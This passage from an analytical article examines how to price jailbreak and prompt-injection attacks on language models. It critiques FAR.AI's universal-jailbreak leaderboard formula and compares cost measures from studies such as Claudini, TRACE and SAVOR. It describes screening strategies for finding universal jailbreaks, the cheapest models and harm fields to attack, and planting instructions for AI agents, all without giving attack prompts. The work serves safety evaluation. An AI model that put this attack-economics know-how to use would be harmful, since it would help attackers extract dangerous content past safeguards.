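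Tuning 25 existing methods, however, took 2,500 trials, while the agent ran 100 experiments and beat the best tuned result on its sixth. But an equal number of trials doesn't mean equal computation, because choosing new settings automatically takes very little, while the GPT-5.5 agent used an average of 2.6 million tokens per experiment.

*Claudini* recommends that researchers either compare new attacks with baselines tuned by an agent or apply the same tuning to their own method. Tuning both the baselines and the new attack gives a more useful comparison, as long as researchers keep tuning requests separate from test requests and report how many trials each attack received.

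### Who should pay the one-off cost

Once researchers publish their work, the next attacker may not have to repeat it. How much that attacker saves depends on what is public.

| Already public | What a later user still pays for |
| --- | --- |
| A description of the attack | Writing the code, tuning, training and running |
| The code | Training, if the attack needs it, and running |
| A trained attacker model | Running |
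| Finished jailbreaks | Target calls |

AdvPrompter's code is public, but a user who has only the code must train the model for 16 hours. The algorithms from *Claudini* need no training, so a user of the published code can skip the search that produced them and only has to run the attacks.

Charging F to the first attacker makes sense for a developer who wants to know how hard it would be to find a new attack. It makes less sense for a developer defending against a published attack, because the one-off cost of anything already public is zero for an attacker who uses it now.

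Reporting F and v separately, so that readers can choose their own n, is more informative than dividing F among all later users. Nobody knows how many later users there will be, and researchers could make the cost per request look as small as they liked by assuming enough of them.

Charging everything to the first attacker still leaves out the earlier work that attacker builds on. The *Claudini* agent started with the code and results of 33 existing methods. When the researchers gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the training examples was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full collection. The search cost a few hundred dollars, but much of its success came from years of published research, which no estimate of F includes.

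A provider can sometimes force attackers to repeat their upfront work by changing the model. If an attack like AdvPrompter needed retraining after every update and the attacker had only 20 requests between updates, training alone would average 48.6 minutes per request. Running a separate GCG search for each request would be faster, at 20.6 minutes each.

Updating the target works as a defence only if it makes the old training useless. AdvPrompter's training needs the probabilities that the target assigns to its output, so Paulus and colleagues trained it against an open model and then used it to attack GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An attacker who does this can try the same trained model again after the provider's update, and pays for retraining only if it no longer works. Updates offer even less protection when the target is open, since anyone who has downloaded the old weights can keep attacking them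 at a cost of v per request.

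## Pricing a jailbreak in dollars on closed models

The bill for attacking a closed model depends on the number and type of tokens, because a provider may charge many times as much for one type as for another.

Suppose a call uses I tokens of new input, H tokens of cached input, O tokens of visible output and R tokens of hidden reasoning. Its cost is

(input price × I) + (cache price × H) + (output price × (O + R)).

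Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and stored, such as a long set of instructions at the start of many prompts. Providers usually charge less for it than for new input. They usually charge for hidden reasoning at the output rate, which is the highest.

As an invented example, suppose that input costs $2 per million tokens and output, including hidden reasoning, costs $10 per million. If a prompt has 3,000 tokens and the model reasons for 4,000 tokens before writing a 500-token answer, the call costs $0.006 for input and $0.045 for output. Hidden reasoning accounts for 78% of the $0.051 total. If the model instead refuses after 300 tokens of reasoning and 50 of text, the call costs $0.0095. Quick refusals therefore make each attempt cheaper, though the attacker may need many more attempts.

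A change in prices can also change which attack is cheaper. Five of these refusals cost $0.0475, slightly less than one full answer. If the provider halved its output price, the full answer would become cheaper, at $0.0285 compared with $0.0388 for the five refusals. A dollar figure should therefore come with a date and a price list.

### Why raw token totals overstate spending

*Jailbreak Foundry* shows how much cached tokens can matter. Its AI agents read a paper about an attack, write code for it and check the result. On a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack, of which 3.24 million were cached. These counts cover building each attack, which is done once, and exclude running it.

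If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as other tokens, the bill would be equivalent to

0.62 + (0.1 × 3.24) ≈ 0.94 million

full-price tokens, about a quarter of the raw total. At half price, it would be equivalent to 2.24 million.

Caching also changes which part of the work looks expensive:

| Agent's job | All tokens | Cached | Not cached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 0.40 million | 0.28 million | 0.12 million |
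| Writing code | 2.65 million | 2.44 million | 0.21 million |
| Checking code | 0.81 million | 0.57 million | 0.24 million |

The cached column adds up to 3.29 million, so one of the published figures is slightly off. Writing code used more than three times as many tokens as checking it, but fewer uncached tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as uncached ones, writing would cost only about 1.5 times as much as checking.

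Even this comparison assumes equal token prices, but the three jobs used models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Since the published totals also don't separate input from output tokens, readers can't convert the 3.86 million tokens into dollars.

### FAR.AI's test of four closed models

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, converted its token counts into dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* of July 2026 compares the safeguards of four companies' flagship models at the time: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

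The leaderboard estimates the price of a "universal" jailbreak, which works on at least 75% of the requests in a field of harm. An attacker can reuse such a jailbreak, unlike a single harmful answer. The five fields are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber, with 72 requests in each.

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which allow more than 100 million combinations. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. Each of these 1,500 variants then had to pass three stages, separately for each model and field:

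| Stage | Requests in the field | Successes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage took 1,500 × 40 = 60,000 attempts per model. Testing every variant on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000.

The random variants included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's set was half the size but included 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's dollar figures all come from the random variants.

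### The formula

FAR.AI multiplies the price per attempt by the number of candidates tried and the number of attempts per candidate. A candidate is one variant that might turn out to be universal. In slightly simplified notation, the cost is

c × (V / W) × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × D.

- c is the average price of an attempt, from the tokens used and the model's API prices.
- V is the number of candidates tested, and W is the number expected to pass as universal. V / W is therefore the average number an attacker tries before finding one.
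- s is the average chance that a candidate passes a quick screen of 8 requests. Every candidate gets the screen, and those that pass get 95 more attempts, for a total of 103.
- D is a correction for near-duplicates, and is never less than 1.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.10, 20 of 1,000 candidates are universal, 10% pass the screen and D is 1. On average, the attacker tries 50 candidates, makes 17.5 attempts on each and spends $87.50. Without the screen, every candidate would get 103 attempts and the cost would be $515.

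The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest number of requests that gives a candidate with a true success rate of 75% at most a 5% chance of being wrongly accepted, and a candidate with a true rate of 85% at least an 80% chance of being accepted. FAR.AI had only 72 requests per field, so the formula includes the cost of a longer check than the one FAR.AI ran.

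FAR.AI computes W as a count that gives less weight to candidates near the threshold. A candidate that worked on exactly 75% of requests adds a little over a third to W, while one that worked on 80% adds nearly 1.

The correction for near-duplicates depends on how many techniques the successful candidates share. If n equally strong jailbreaks all overlap with each other by a share r, then

D = 1 + (n − 1) × r.

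For ten jailbreaks, D ranges from 1 if they are completely different to 10 if they are identical. FAR.AI argues that the price should be higher when all ten are versions of one idea, because they expose a model less than ten separate ideas would.

This argument doesn't fit the attacker in the formula, who tries candidates in random order. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work, the first one tried has a 1% chance of success, however similar the ten are. If all 1,000 work and each pair overlaps by 10%, D is about 101, so the formula gives about 101 attempts, even though the first would succeed. The correction is more relevant to a developer, who might be able to block ten near-duplicates with one fix.

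### Different prices from the same data

The plainest price is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI gives an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula gives higher prices in every field:

| Field | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
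| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 could therefore cost $58 or $954, depending on the definition. All the field prices are above the overall average, probably because of the longer confirmation test and the correction for near-duplicates. Splitting the results by field can't explain the increase, because a jailbreak that works in three fields counts once in the overall average but three times across the field averages, which should lower the field prices.

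Grok 4.5 is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini 3.1 Pro under every definition. Gemini costs 4.8 times as much by the plain average, 1.9 times as much for explosives when the attacker screens, and 6.5 times as much for cyber when the attacker doesn't. Screening can also change the order of the fields, since Gemini's cheapest field is chemical with screening and explosives without it.

Screening matters so much because most candidates fail early. The ratio between the two Grok columns implies that roughly 7% to 15% of candidates pass the screen, so the attacker skips the long test for the rest. Screening with one or three requests costs less than FAR.AI's choice of eight. The median price across the five fields for Grok is $925 with no screen, $129 with one request, $122 with three, $164 with eight and $323 with thirty.

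### What "more than $14.2k" means

When no candidate is universal, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite price. In these cases, FAR.AI replaces W with 3, using a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If 0.3% of all possible candidates worked, the chance of finding none in a sample of 1,000 would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that does.

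The result is a lower bound on average spending, although FAR.AI describes it as the least an attacker "will have to spend". If exactly 3 candidates in 1,000 worked, half of attackers would find one within 231 tries and spend less than about $9,800. The bound also applies only to combinations of FAR.AI's 67 techniques.

FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound for all four models, although their prices per attempt differ and the formula includes that price. It doesn't explain why. A caption in the leaderboard's appendix links the bound to the settings of the calculation, so FAR.AI probably calculated one bound from a common price and used it for every model.

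The published averages support this explanation. Testing 333 candidates with 103 attempts each takes about 34,300 attempts, so a bound of $14,200 works out to 41 cents per attempt. Grok's 63 jailbreaks at $58 each cost about $3,650 in total, and the first stage alone took 40,000 attempts for the random variants, so the average attempt cost at most about 9 cents. The same calculation gives at most 13 cents for Gemini. At these prices, the biological bounds would be about $3,100 for Grok and $4,300 for Gemini, even without a screen.

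The bound also stays the same whether or not the attacker screens, which doesn't fit the formula. If almost no candidates pass the screen, each one takes 8 attempts instead of 103, and the bound should fall to

$14,200 × 8 / 103 ≈ $1,100.

When FAR.AI checked different settings, adding a one-request screen lowered the bound only from $14,200 to $13,900. Such a small drop would make sense if nearly every candidate passed the screen, but the bound is for cases where no universal jailbreak was found.

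This affects the headline result in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that prices differed by more than a hundredfold. With a screen, the $14,200 bound is 139 times Grok's lowest price, but a $1,100 bound would be only 11 times that price. Without a screen, where the formula and the bound agree, the gap is 20 times. The true gap could still be more than a hundredfold, because $14,200 is a lower bound and the two strongest models may have no universal jailbreak of this kind. Those two clearly did better than the other two, but their bounds are identical, so we can't tell from them which model is stronger.

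### Why the biological prices are especially uncertain

Checked against human labels, FAR.AI's automated judges missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If these misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score 67% and fail the 75% test.

The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because ten of the expert's variants passed the biological test on an older model, Grok 4.3. The providers' filters are another likely reason for the lack of successes. Without any jailbreak, the interfaces for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected more than 80% of biological requests before the model wrote anything. Still, judges that miss a quarter of successes probably make every price in the table too high.

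### Costs and attacks outside the price

FAR.AI says its prices are for an attacker who already has its tools. They exclude the one-off costs of collecting the 67 techniques, writing the software and preparing the test requests. For anyone without those tools, FAR.AI recommends using the figures only to compare models.

These prices also exclude labour. The expert's variants were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But if the expert's time cost $100 an hour, 35 minutes would cancel out the whole $58 for Grok. Expert help is more likely to pay off on Gemini, where $278 would buy almost three hours.

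The formula's cost per attempt covers only the target model, but FAR.AI also ran three automated judges on every response. If judging made up the same share of total spending as in *AutoRISE*, the $102 cost for Grok would rise to between $222 and $364, unless the attacker read the responses instead of using automated judges.

Other choices make the prices too high. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, which it says generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. More reasoning also adds billed output tokens. An attacker who chose a lower level might therefore need fewer attempts and pay less for each.

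The most important attacks FAR.AI left out are those that adapt to the target's answers. Running them on so many variants and requests would have cost too much. FAR.AI acknowledges that they can work especially well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

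There is evidence that the omission matters for Claude Fable 5. In the red-team study described earlier, TAP, which does adapt, succeeded against the model hundreds of times. Those successes were on individual requests, not universal jailbreaks, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's result. But someone who needs only one answer may be able to get it for far less than $14,200.

### Average spending divided by the success rate

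The price of a single answer is simpler to estimate. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, define the cost per successful jailbreak as

average spending per request / ASR,

where the average includes failed requests, as in the earlier counts of calls per success. FAR.AI's plain average works the same way, with candidates in place of requests. It spent about $3.65 per random candidate on Grok 4.5, and 6.3% of them were universal, which gives $58.

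This method needs only two numbers, but it becomes unstable when successes are rare. Miah and colleagues used it to test a defence in which the model reasons about the whole conversation before answering. Against one attack, the defence cut the ASR from 86.7% to 1.7% and raised the cost per success 122-fold. The test set had 120 requests, so 1.7% means two successes. With the same average spending, the factor would have been about 81 with three successes and 244 with one. With none, the cost per success would be infinite, a problem that FAR.AI's bound is meant to solve.

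Cost per success also hides differences between requests. Suppose an attack spends $1 on each of 100 requests and succeeds on all 50 easy ones but none of the 50 hard ones. The cost per success is $2, but the attack might fail on a hard request no matter how much it spends.

Miah and colleagues count conversation turns, separate attempts, search iterations or rewordings, depending on the attack, rather than dollars. They divide the count with the defence by the count without it, so the unit cancels out. The ratio holds for dollars only if each turn or attempt costs the same in both cases.

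In long conversations, input tokens probably grow faster than the number of turns, because each new turn usually sends the earlier ones again. If every turn adds 500 tokens, five turns use 7,500 input tokens in total and ten turns use 27,500. A defence that doubles the number of turns from five to ten would then multiply the input by 3.7, although caching could reduce the effect on the bill.

The defence also added an average of 521 reasoning tokens per turn during attacks and 251 in ordinary conversations. If a provider charged for these tokens, counting turns alone would understate the price of an attack, and ordinary users would pay more too.

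### One price list for every method

Dollar comparisons can also be unfair because researchers run different attacks on differently priced models. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using one tokenizer and one price list for every method. They price input tokens at $0.14 per million and output tokens at $0.28 per million, with no discount for caching. They study indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, but the same accounting would work for jailbreaks.

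At these prices, their own method, SAVOR, costs less than $0.0001 per test case, which they report as the lowest attack-generation cost. $0.0001 would buy about 700 input tokens or 350 output tokens.

The figure covers only the calls that write the attack text. It excludes the separate call SAVOR makes to choose a strategy for each case, and the 1,600 earlier runs of the target agent from which SAVOR learned its strategies. IterInject, a competing method, fills in templates without calling a model, so its generation cost is zero. However, it runs the target five times per test case, while SAVOR runs it once. If running the target is the main expense, IterInject could cost more overall.

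Applying the same token price to every method can also reverse which one appears more expensive. Suppose method A uses 10,000 tokens on a model that costs $1 per million tokens, and method B uses 4,000 on one that costs $5 per million. A actually costs $0.01 and B costs $0.02, but at a single price A would appear to cost 2.5 times as much as B.

It would be reasonable to ignore the difference in price if tests showed that B worked equally well on the cheaper model. When Hou and colleagues changed the model that wrote SAVOR's attacks from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate fell from 84.5% to 63.0% on one benchmark and rose from 81.7% to 88.3% on another. An attacker choosing between the two models would also need their prices.
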